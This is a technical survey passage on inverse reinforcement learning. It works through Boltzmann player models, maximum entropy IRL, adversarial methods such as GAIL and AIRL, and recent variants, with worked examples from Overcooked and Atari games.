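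The usual solution is to assume a Boltzmann-rational player, who picks better actions more often but not always:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value of an action under the reward being considered, and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. With two actions worth 10 and 8, the probability of the better one is

$$\frac{e^{10\beta}}{e^{10\beta} + e^{8\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta}}$$

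This is 0.88 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.55 when $\beta = 0.1$. The player chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and gets closer to perfect play as $\beta$ grows.

Under this model, the learner can use a player's mistakes to estimate how strongly the player prefers one action to another, but only relative to $\beta$. Going left nine times out of ten suggests that $e^{\beta \Delta} = 9$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value between left and right, so $\Delta \approx 2.2/\beta$. Doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ would produce the same behavior. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, estimating $\beta$ requires some reward that is already known. Many researchers set $\beta$ to 1.

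The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the game's rewards. In the kitchen example with a finished soup, a step towards the serving area was worth 19.2, standing still 19.0 and a step the wrong way 18.8. A cook choosing among these three with $\beta = 1$ would step towards the serving area only 40% of the time. A $\beta$ of about 20 raises that to 98%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating $\beta$ is especially harmful to the inferred reward.

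*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the Boltzmann formula as follows. Suppose we know only that a player's choices earn a satisfactory reward on average. Many patterns of choice would fit, and the Boltzmann pattern is the most random of them, so it adds no further assumptions.

People often repeat the same mistake, but the Boltzmann model treats each mistake as independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who has three routes to work and takes the same one four days in a row, although another is shorter. If the reward is known to favour the shortest route, the model still predicts that route on day five. They tested a version of the Boltzmann model on the human Overcooked games, with the true score as the known reward. It predicted the players' actions no better than chance in all three kitchens they tried.

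Their alternative applies the same exponential rule to whole policies, so observing a habit once raises the predicted probability of seeing it again. With less than three minutes of play from each player, it predicted their actions nearly as well as a behavior-cloned model did. Other models change a different part of the decision problem. *Human irrationality* (2021) models short-sightedness by changing the discount factor and optimism by changing the transition probabilities.

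The simple Boltzmann player is still the most common player model in reward inference. It gives every recording a probability under every candidate reward, so a learner can search for the reward that makes the recordings most likely.

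## Fitting a reward by maximum entropy

Maximum entropy IRL searches for the reward function that makes the recorded play most likely. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008, using a model of the player much like the Boltzmann-rational one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls a later version the most popular formulation of IRL.

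### Two uses for an onion

Suppose a cook who picks up an onion can either share it with the partner or cook it. In the recordings, players share the onion in 20% of cases and cook it in 80%. Let sharing earn a reward of $\theta$ and cooking a reward of 0. The method assumes that the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so

$$P(\text{share}) = \frac{e^\theta}{e^\theta + 1}$$

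The average log-probability of a recorded choice is then $L(\theta) = 0.2\,\theta - \log(e^\theta + 1)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = 0.2 - P(\text{share})$$

This is how often the players shared, minus how often the model shares under the current reward. At $\theta = 0$ the model shares half the time, so the slope is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$ and the reward for sharing should fall. If each update adds the slope to $\theta$, the fit proceeds as follows:

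| Updates | Reward for sharing | Model's probability of sharing | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.43 | −0.23 |
| 2 | −0.53 | 0.37 | −0.17 |
| 10 | −1.21 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Limit | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0 |

The limit is $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 3.61 for sharing and 5 for cooking would fit equally well. If nobody in the recordings ever shared, the slope would be negative at every $\theta$, and the reward for sharing would fall without limit unless the fit included a penalty on large weights.

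Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In their models of dynamic discrete choice, which Rawat and Rust compare with IRL, a person always picks the best action, but the researcher cannot see everything that makes it best. The cooks who shared may have had a good reason that the recording leaves out, such as a partner who had asked for an onion. In maximum entropy IRL, the same choices count as random deviations. Both interpretations give −1.39, so we cannot tell from the fit which one is right.

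### From one choice to a whole game

A whole game is a long sequence of choices, called a trajectory $\tau$. Its discounted feature totals are $\phi(\tau)$, and $\mu_E$ is the average of these totals over the demonstrations. Many patterns of play have this same average. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm accepts any of them, whereas Ziebart's method picks the most random one, on the same grounds as the Boltzmann formula. Gleave and Toyer mention another justification, which is that the most random pattern would minimise the expected prediction loss if an adversary could choose the true pattern from all those that fit.

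In a game without randomness, the task is to maximise the entropy $-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$ while keeping $\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) = \mu_E$ and $\sum_\tau p(\tau) = 1$. The standard technique gives each constraint a multiplier, here $\theta$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the sum, and sets the derivative to zero:

$$-\log p(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot \phi(\tau) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $p(\tau)$ gives

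$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta \cdot \phi(\tau'))$$

The multipliers act as reward weights, and $\theta \cdot \phi(\tau)$ is the total reward of the trajectory, although the derivation did not assume that the player had a reward.

The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations and its gradient are

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \mu_E - \log Z, \qquad \nabla L = \mu_E - \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)$$

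As with the onion, the gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. The two counts are equal at the best fit, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the player's own reward also applies here.

Every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum, but several sets of weights can reach it. For example, the weight can be divided between the coin and the right-hand end of the corridor in different ways that fit equally well, and updates that start from zero split it evenly.

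### The algorithm step by step

The sum $Z$ covers every possible trajectory. A single cook with six actions has about $10^{78}$ possible action sequences in 100 timesteps, so a program cannot add them up one by one. Soft value iteration gets the same result by working through situations instead:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

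The policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. The equations for $Q$ and $V$ differ from the ordinary Bellman equation only in using a "soft" maximum over actions instead of the usual maximum. For two actions worth 10 and 8, the soft maximum is 10.13, and for two actions worth 10 each it is 10.69. The amount above 10 is a bonus for randomness, so the modelled player slightly prefers situations that leave several good actions open.

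The full algorithm is:

1. Average the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations.
2. Start with any weights, such as zero.
3. Run soft value iteration with the current weights to get a policy.
4. Start from the game's opening situation and push probability forward one timestep at a time, using the policy and the transitions. Adding up each situation's discounted probability over time gives its expected visits.
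5. Multiply the visits by the features to get the expected feature counts.
6. Move the weights a small step in the direction of the demonstrated counts minus the expected ones, then return to step 3. Stop when the difference is close to zero.

Programmers often get the expected counts slightly wrong. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) reviewed existing implementations and found that they only approximate these counts. Computing the counts exactly improved the learned rewards in their experiments.

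Step 3 is the repeated solving that makes IRL slow. It is practical when a program can list all the situations and where each action leads, as on a road map. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, which fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the overall quality of its routes by 16–24%. A video game played from the screen has far too many situations to list.

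### Games with random outcomes

The trajectory formula assumes that each action has a certain result. In a game with chance in it, an obvious repair is to multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions. Gleave and Toyer use a small example to show why this fails. A player can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise incurs a penalty of 100. Without discounting, the repaired formula gives:

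| Trajectory | Weight | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | $e^{1} = 2.72$ | 67% |
| Shortcut, reaches the goal | $0.5\,e^{1} = 1.36$ | 33% |
| Shortcut, incurs the penalty | $0.5\,e^{-100} \approx 0$ | about 0% |

In this model, the player takes the shortcut a third of the time and always gets lucky, which no real player can guarantee. If the recorded players all took the safe path because they feared the penalty, the model would still predict the shortcut at least a third of the time, however large a penalty the learner tried. With strong enough discounting, it would even predict the shortcut more often than the safe path, because the shortcut is faster.

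Ziebart's 2010 version, maximum causal entropy IRL, corrects this by changing which randomness counts. It maximises the randomness of the player's choices, each measured given the situation at that moment:

$$H = \sum_t \gamma^t\, H(A_t \mid S_t)$$

"Causal" means an action can depend on the past but not on how later chance events turn out, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. The entropy of whole trajectories also includes the game's own randomness. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy" and notes that it can draw a policy towards unpredictable parts of the game.

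The soft value iteration above follows the causal version, because it averages over the next situations before taking any exponential. In the example, the shortcut is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -49.5$ and the safe path is worth 1, so the modelled player takes the shortcut with probability about $10^{-22}$.

*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical when each action has only one possible result. An emulated Atari game meets this condition, but the kitchen does not if the researcher treats the partner as part of the environment, because the cook cannot know what the partner will do next.

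### A network in place of the weights

A weighted sum of features cannot represent a reward that depends on how features combine. In the kitchen, a clean dish may be worth fetching only when a soup is nearly ready. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network $r_\theta(s)$, which makes the method a form of deep IRL. By the chain rule, the gradient becomes

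$$\nabla L = \sum_s \big(\text{demonstrated visits to } s - \text{expected visits to } s\big)\, \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s)$$

If players visit a situation three times per game and the current reward predicts one visit, the error for that situation is +2. Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, passes this error back through the layers and adjusts the parameters to raise the situation's reward. Similar situations share parameters, so their rewards rise too. The original method is the special case with a single layer. With a deeper network, the argument from matching features no longer applies, but the procedure still maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations.

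Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on artificial grids, using demonstrations from a program that took random actions 30% of the time. In one test, every cell was red or blue, and each cell's features were the colours of the nine cells in the 3 by 3 square centred on it. A cell had a positive reward if exactly four of the nine were blue, a negative reward if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of these features can represent this rule. The network reconstructed the rewards accurately, while a method based on Gaussian processes, which infers rewards from similar examples, gave inaccurate values for colour combinations it had not been trained on.

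In another test, where rewards depended on the distance to coloured objects, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to perform as well. It needed even more when it had to work out the distances from a map of the objects, though it approached the same performance.

### Sampling play instead of solving the game

Deep IRL still solves the whole game at every update, so it needs the transition probabilities. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, removed this requirement by sampling. The gradient needs only the average features of play under the current reward. A program can estimate that average from play by any policy that sometimes does everything the reward favours, as long as it weights each sampled trajectory $\tau_j$ by

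$$w_j = \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here $R_\theta(\tau_j)$ is the trajectory's total reward and $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability that the sampling policy produces it. Suppose the reward for sharing an onion is −1.39 and the sampling policy shares half the time. Ten samples might then include five of sharing and five of cooking. Each sharing sample has weight $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, and each cooking sample has weight $1/0.5 = 2$. The weighted frequency of sharing is $2.5/(2.5 + 10) = 0.2$, which is correct for this reward even though half the samples involve sharing.

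In a long game, a random sampler almost never serves a soup, so the estimate would depend on a few lucky trajectories. The method therefore updates the reward, uses reinforcement learning to move the sampling policy a little towards play that the new reward favours, collects more play and repeats. The policy need not be optimal at any stage, because the weights correct for the difference.

Finn and colleagues found this adaptation crucial. They also had to include demonstrations among the samples when batches were small. Otherwise the learner could keep raising the reward of demonstrated play with no similar sample to raise $Z$, and the objective often grew without limit.

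The experiments used simulated and real robots, one of which learned to place a dish gently in a rack. The reinforcement learning step approximated the robot's motion with linear equations over short stretches. This approximation suits a robot arm better than a game in which one button press opens a door. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) later replaced the importance weights with a discriminator.

### Reading the reward off the values

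Another group of methods learns the values first. Rearranging the first equation of soft value iteration gives

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The reward for an action is the value of taking it minus the discounted value expected afterwards. Because $V$ can be computed from $Q$, a single network for $Q$ determines both the policy and the reward, so the learner doesn't have to train two networks against each other.

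*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses soft values to imitate players without recovering a reward. The agent stores the demonstrations in its memory and gives each demonstrated step a reward of 1 and each step of its own practice a reward of 0. It then learns soft values from equal amounts of both. Because values spread backwards from the demonstrated steps, the agent, unlike a clone, learns to return to familiar situations after a mistake.

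A car racing game showed the difference clearly. Reddy and colleagues trained agents either from the normal start or with the car turned 90 degrees to the track, a position that the demonstrations never showed:

| Player | Score, normal start | Score, car turned sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 704 | 480 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Behaviour cloning | 698 | −45 |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 |

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) takes its reward from a discriminator. SQIL also beat cloning and GAIL on the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. For this comparison, Reddy and colleagues had corrected a bias in the original GAIL that can reward an agent just for staying alive. With the bias left in, GAIL matched SQIL on Space Invaders and beat it on Breakout, two games in which losing a life ended the episode.

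Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, did recover a reward. Their method trains the $Q$ network to maximise, apart from a penalty on large rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

The first term is the total reward that the values imply for the demonstrations, and the second is the soft value of the opening situation $s_0$, which serves as $\log Z$. On Atari games, Garg and colleagues reported results 3 to 7 times better than those of earlier methods, with a third of the practice. They also found that the implied rewards correlated strongly with the true ones on standard benchmarks. A correlation on familiar play is weaker evidence than training a new agent on the implied reward, because that agent may reach situations where the implied and true rewards differ.

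Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, show that SQIL and IQ-Learn both maximise a penalised version of the maximum entropy likelihood. They also note that rewards derived from values are tied to the transitions of the game in which the agent learned. In the corridor, the value of pressing "right" includes everything that follows from moving right. If the learner misjudges what follows, the error enters the reward and can mislead a new agent once the buttons swap functions. Chen and colleagues therefore keep a separate reward network.

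### Steadier and simpler fitting

Research since 2025 has tried to make the fitting more stable or to avoid the repeated solving. None of the three methods below has published results on video games, so whether they would help there is unknown.

Trust-region reward optimisation, from the same 2025 paper, deals with updates that are too large. In the onion example, a step 20 times as large would take the reward for sharing from 0 to −6 in one update. The model would then share only 0.25% of the time, and the average log-likelihood would drop from −0.69 to −1.20, compared with a best possible value of −0.50. In a long game, nobody can know the right step size in advance.

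The method uses the old policy and the largest change in the reward of any action to calculate a lower bound on the new likelihood, and picks the reward that maximises this bound. The likelihood cannot fall, because the bound equals the current likelihood when the reward stays the same. This guarantee requires an exactly optimal policy for each reward. The practical version, PIRO, replaces the bound with adaptive step sizes, so it only approximates the guarantee. PIRO matched or beat earlier methods on simulated robots, and the team also applied it to recordings of animal behaviour.

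GenPQR, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), removes the loop between reward and policy. It starts from an awkward fact: the log-probabilities of a clone are already a perfect maximum entropy reward. If every action earns $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, then $V$ is zero everywhere and the best soft policy is $\pi$ itself. Such a reward explains all the play but adds nothing to the clone. To get a more meaningful reward, the researcher has to supply an assumption, such as that one reference action $a_0$ always earns zero. The method then has three steps:

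1. Train a classifier to predict the player's action, which gives $\log \pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Fit $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s', a_0)]$ by repeated regression on the recordings, using each round's estimate to calculate the next round's targets.
3. Set the reward to $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_0)$.

In the onion example, let cooking be the reference action and let the game end after the choice. The reward for sharing is then $\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.8 = -1.39$, the same as before, but found without gradient steps on a reward.

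In a synthetic test with 40 actions, the mean squared error of GenPQR's rewards stayed below 0.5, while that of its predecessor, DeepPQR, rose above 4. DeepPQR relies on recorded uses of the reference action, which became rare as the number of actions grew, whereas GenPQR learns from all actions. The reference action is difficult to choose in games, because players sometimes even "do nothing", which seems a natural choice, on purpose. Rare actions also cause problems, because a small error in a tiny probability becomes a large error in its logarithm.

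*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loop with a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by removing noise from a random one in small steps. The network learns the direction in which a slight change would make an action more like the expert's. Under the maximum entropy model with a uniform reference policy, this is also the direction in which $Q$ rises fastest. The method, LFIRL, fits $Q$ to these directions and estimates $V$ from $Q$. The directions show only how actions compare within a situation, so LFIRL then estimates a correction for each situation and calculates the reward from the corrected values.

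In tests on mazes and simulated manipulation tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, LFIRL trained two to three times as fast as the fastest competing method in most settings and recovered rewards at least as well. The method relies on making small changes to an action, which is possible with a mouse or an analogue stick but not with a button that is either pressed or released.

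## Fitting a reward from screen images with a discriminator

Guided cost learning samples play instead of solving the game, but it weights whole games, so a few of them can dominate the estimate. A discriminator works on single steps. It is a network that takes a situation and an action and outputs the probability $D$ that they came from the demonstrations rather than the learner's own play. The network can be one that processes images, so this approach can in principle infer a reward from the screen.

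### Imitation without a lasting reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, took the idea from image generation, where one network produces fake pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones. Their method, GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. Let the current policy play, and record it.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise $D$ on demonstrated steps and lower it on the learner's steps.
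3. Improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, with $-\log(1 - D)$ as the reward.

Ho and Ermon instead define $D$ as the probability that the learner produced the step, but the procedure is the same. They proved that if a researcher fits an unrestricted reward by maximum causal entropy and then trains an agent on it, the agent meets each situation, and takes each action there, as often as the expert does. GAIL aims for that match directly, which is enough for a researcher who only needs the behaviour.

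"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. On the simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. It equalled the expert on the humanoid, where behaviour cloning never got above 60%. But GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

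The onion example shows why GAIL leaves no reusable reward. Players share an onion in 20% of cases and cook it in 80%. The best possible discriminator outputs the players' frequency divided by the sum of the players' and the learner's frequencies, which gives:

| Learner shares | $D$, sharing | $D$, cooking | Reward for sharing | Reward for cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
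| 20% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% of the time | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.10 | 0.64 |

A learner that shares too often gets more reward by cooking, and one that shares too rarely gets more by sharing, so training moves it towards 20%. At that point the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so a new agent trained on a frozen copy would have no reason to prefer either action. Saving an earlier version doesn't help, because a new agent would always cook under the first row's rewards and always share under the last row's. The rewards describe the difference between the players and one learner. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* therefore does not fully count GAIL as IRL, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that GAIL's rewards may not correspond to any true reward.

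### Taking the learner out of the discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the form of the discriminator so that a reward remains at the end. In their method, AIRL,

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learner's probability of taking the action. The program already has this number, so training the discriminator adjusts only $f$. If $f = 0$ and $\pi(a \mid s) = 0.25$, then $D = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$.

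The policy's reward in AIRL is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$. Here $D = 0.8$, so the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The expression simplifies to $f - \log \pi$. The $-\log \pi$ term is largest for actions the learner rarely takes, so it acts as the bonus for randomness in maximum entropy IRL.

In the onion example, the best discriminator's odds, $D/(1-D)$, equal the players' probability of an action divided by the learner's. AIRL's formula sets the same odds to $\exp f / \pi$, where $\pi$ is the learner's probability, so $\pi$ cancels. This leaves $f = \ln 0.2 = -1.61$ for sharing and $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ for cooking in every row of the table. The difference is −1.39, as in the maximum entropy fit. In a longer game, the learner's choices also affect which situations come up, so the cancellation is exact only once the learner plays as the players do.

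At that point, however, $f$ is just the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is no more use than a clone. In the coin corridor, it would pay for pressing "right", and after the buttons swapped functions, it would lead a new agent away from the coin. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms with $h$ are a form of potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the best policy the same. They can account for the value of getting closer to the goal. The remaining term, $g$, depends only on the situation, so it cannot reward pressing a particular button. After training, the researcher keeps $g$ as the reward and discards $h$. If the same action in the same situation always has the same result, the true reward also depends only on the situation, and the game meets a further condition described below, then $g$ equals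 the true reward plus a constant.

Two simulated tasks tested whether $g$ still works when the environment changes. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall, and the opening was moved to the right for the test. Only AIRL with a situation-only reward consistently led new agents to the goal. In the second, the team learned a reward from a running four-legged robot, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. A new agent trained on the learned reward turned the robot round and crawled forward on its hind legs. The reward clearly carried over, since this agent scored 130 and the policy GAIL had learned on the original robot scored −59, but an agent trained on the true reward scored 316.

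Basing the reward only on situations makes imitation worse when the true reward also depends on actions. When the task stayed the same, AIRL with an unrestricted reward imitated about as well as GAIL. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with the unrestricted reward and 892 with the situation-only one.

### Disputes over when the reward carries over

The guarantee for $g$ requires every situation in the game to be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two situations are directly linked if some situation can lead to either of them in one step.

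In a version of the coin corridor that never ends, suppose the player has to move left or right at every timestep. Each step leads from an odd-numbered cell to an even-numbered one or back, so no cell leads to both kinds, and no odd cell is linked to an even one. The player would then receive a bonus for standing on odd cells every second step, whatever they did, and no one could tell from recordings whether the reward contains it. In a new game that allows standing still, an agent with this bonus might stop on an odd cell and never fetch the coin. Allowing the player to stand still in the original game would link all the cells and remove the problem.

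Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe later studies in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and which blamed this condition or gaps in the proof. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a case that meets the condition although AIRL cannot recover the reward up to a constant. Both papers propose a different test. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be the table of probabilities that the expert moves from each of $n$ situations to each other one, and $I$ the identity matrix. The test is

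$$\operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{P} - I) = n - 1$$

In plain terms, the expert's play must end up in the same part of the game wherever it starts. Zhang and colleagues show that randomly generated tables almost always meet this condition when $n$ is large. They conclude that poor transfer comes from unstable reinforcement learning, not from AIRL itself. They propose using the PPO algorithm while learning the reward, because it learns only from its current policy's play. To train the new agent, they propose SAC, because it reuses old play and so needs less practice.

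The endless corridor casts doubt on this conclusion, because a player who sometimes wanders over all of it passes the rank test, yet the bonus on odd cells remains undetermined. A step in a real game also leads to only a few other situations, unlike a step in a random table.

According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward learned from experts who are only approximately optimal can also do very badly in a new environment, even when two perfect experts in the same two settings would have determined the reward up to a constant.

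### AIRL meets video games

Tucker and colleagues were the first to try AIRL on video games. They knew of only one earlier work on IRL in video games, which trained a classifier once and used it as a fixed reward. That method rarely beat cloning.

They give three reasons why games are harder than simulated robots, including the far larger input from the screen and abrupt changes in reward. A robot's reward usually rises smoothly as it nears its goal, so an approximate reward function still guides it in the right direction, whereas a near miss in a shooting game earns nothing.

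Games also often have several equally good moves. In nearly the same situation, an expert may dodge an obstacle by swerving left in one recording and right in another. A reward network that smooths over such cases gives both directions a similar reward everywhere. An agent trained on that reward can swerve a little left, then a little right, and hit the obstacle. To avoid this, the network has to learn a sharp boundary where the better direction changes, and such a boundary is hard to represent.

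The team began with a minimal adaptation of AIRL. They used image-processing networks for the policy and the reward, replaced continuous movements with button presses, and trained the policy with PPO. This baseline never did better than random play on Atari games. They then made three changes.

AIRL compares the demonstrations with the learner's most recent stretch of play, which was 1,024 timesteps long here. With so little data, the discriminator can memorise the frames, and its output then carries little information about how to play better. The team kept the learner's last several stretches, so each round of discriminator training used up to about 16,000 frames.

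The reward changes every time the discriminator does. If its average falls from 2 to −5, the value estimates the agent learned under the old reward are far too high. After each round of discriminator training, the team therefore normalised the rewards, shifting and rescaling them to keep their mean and spread constant. They argue that this leaves the best policy the same, which is true when every game lasts equally long. In a game that can end early, however, adding a constant changes how much an agent gains by staying alive.

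**A pixel-class autoencoder.** Standard autoencoders minimise the average error over all pixels, so they lose little by leaving out a ball that covers only a few. The team made use of the fact that simple games draw their screens in a small number of colours. For each pixel $x$, their network outputs a probability $p_k$ for each type of object $k$, and each type has its own typical brightness $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$:

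$$P(x) = \sum_k p_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Training maximises the probability of the real screens. On frames from Pong, the new design drew the ball much more sharply than a conventional autoencoder, which almost erased it in one case. Both had about the same average error, so that measure is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has kept important details such as the ball.

#### Results in Catcher and Enduro

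The team tested the method on two games, each with eight demonstrations from a program trained on the true score. In Catcher, the player moves a paddle to catch falling blocks, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for each miss. The best versions played nearly as well as the expert. Most of the improvement came from the larger dataset. Including actions in the reward made no difference, and neither did the autoencoder, perhaps because the screen is so simple. Results varied widely between runs for every version.

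Enduro is an Atari racing game with curves, collisions and colours that change over time. The expert scored over 400 points, while the baseline and random play scored zero. With the larger dataset, the learner scored some points, whether the reward network received the screen or the autoencoder's short list of numbers. It had apparently learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. The team considers normalising the reward necessary for stable training, but published no comparison that isolates its effect.

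These scores come from the policy that trained alongside the reward. The team did not freeze the reward and train a new agent on it, so the near-expert play in Catcher shows that the changing reward guided training well, but it doesn't show that the final reward is good by itself.

#### Testing the discriminator for overfitting

The team tested whether the discriminator had memorised the eight recordings by showing it new games by the same expert and counting how often it classified them as the learner's play. They took 50% as the ideal rate, since a discriminator can only guess once the learner matches the expert. A higher rate means the discriminator recognises the particular recordings rather than the expert's way of playing.

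The larger dataset drastically cut the rate of overfitting in both games. In Enduro, the autoencoder helped even more. The discriminator overfitted less with 1,024 frames encoded as short lists than with about 16,000 frames of raw screens. Yet the size of the dataset affected how well the learner played more than the autoencoder did. Overfitting is therefore only part of the problem, and a larger dataset must have some other benefit that this test does not measure.

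Tucker and colleagues trained the autoencoder on random play, which rarely reaches the later parts of a game. They suggested retraining it on the learner's own games as the learner improves. They also expected a new method for restraining the discriminator to reduce the remaining overfitting.

### Limiting what the discriminator knows

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for dealing with a discriminator that is too accurate. Suppose a learner plays badly, then slightly better, and a very accurate discriminator outputs 0.001 and 0.002. GAIL's rewards for the two attempts are also about 0.001 and 0.002, so the reward barely increases when the play improves. A less certain discriminator might output 0.3 and 0.4, for rewards of 0.36 and 0.51.

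To keep the discriminator uncertain, an encoder $E$ first turns each situation $s$ into a short random code $z$, and the discriminator receives only the code. Training limits how much information the codes carry about the situations:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(E(z \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\big] \le I_c$$

The left side measures how far the codes are, on average, from pure noise. Telling two kinds of play apart perfectly takes one bit of information, so a limit $I_c$ below one bit prevents perfect separation. The program raises the penalty for information when the codes exceed the limit and lowers it otherwise. This adjusts the noise automatically, whereas earlier methods added a fixed amount of noise to the input.

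Combining the bottleneck with GAIL gives VAIL (variational adversarial imitation learning). VAIL trained a simulated humanoid to perform acrobatic skills from motion-capture recordings and could also learn movements from video. Peng and colleagues also combined the bottleneck with AIRL and learned rewards that new agents could use in changed settings. VAIL has since done poorly on Atari games when given very short demonstrations.

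### Beating the expert through curiosity

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, tested VAIL and their own method, ILDE (imitation learning with double exploration), on six Atari games. Each demonstration was 10% of what an expert program did before losing its first life, which is about 200 steps in Demon Attack and 12 in Star Gunner. ILDE adds up three rewards:

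- an imitation reward from VAIL's discriminator;
- a curiosity reward, which comes from a model trained on the demonstration to predict the next screen and is high where the prediction is wrong;
- an exploration bonus for situations unlike the others that the agent has recently visited.

The table gives average true scores over ten runs. "Curiosity only" is an earlier method called GIRIL.

| Game | Expert | Imitation only (VAIL) | Curiosity only | ILDE without curiosity | ILDE without bonus | ILDE without imitation | Full ILDE |
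|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 91 | 8,524 | 3,233 | 8,521 | 11,453 | 11,453 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 979 | 72,381 | 143 | 78,513 | 60,931 | 64,498 |
| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 5,081 | 25,203 | 5,412 | 18,179 | 43,708 | 59,109 |
| Q\*bert | 6,246 | 3,754 | 76,491 | 10,849 | 26,900 | 54,169 | 70,566 |
| Krull | 6,520 | 7,937 | 20,935 | 857 | 16,715 | 27,495 | 23,716 |
| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 219 | 542 | 764 | 478 | 16,526 | 25,361 |
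| Average, relative to expert | 1.00 | 0.37 | 4.87 | 0.64 | 3.50 | 4.71 | 5.33 |

Full ILDE beat the expert in all six games, averaging 5.33 times the expert's score, but most of the gain came from curiosity. Removing the imitation reward lowered the average to 4.71 times the expert's score, while removing curiosity lowered it to 0.64. The imitation reward seems to help in Battle Zone and Star Gunner. However, scores vary so much between runs (70,566 ± 75,310 in Q\*bert) that the difference between 4.71 and 5.33 is weak evidence of a benefit.

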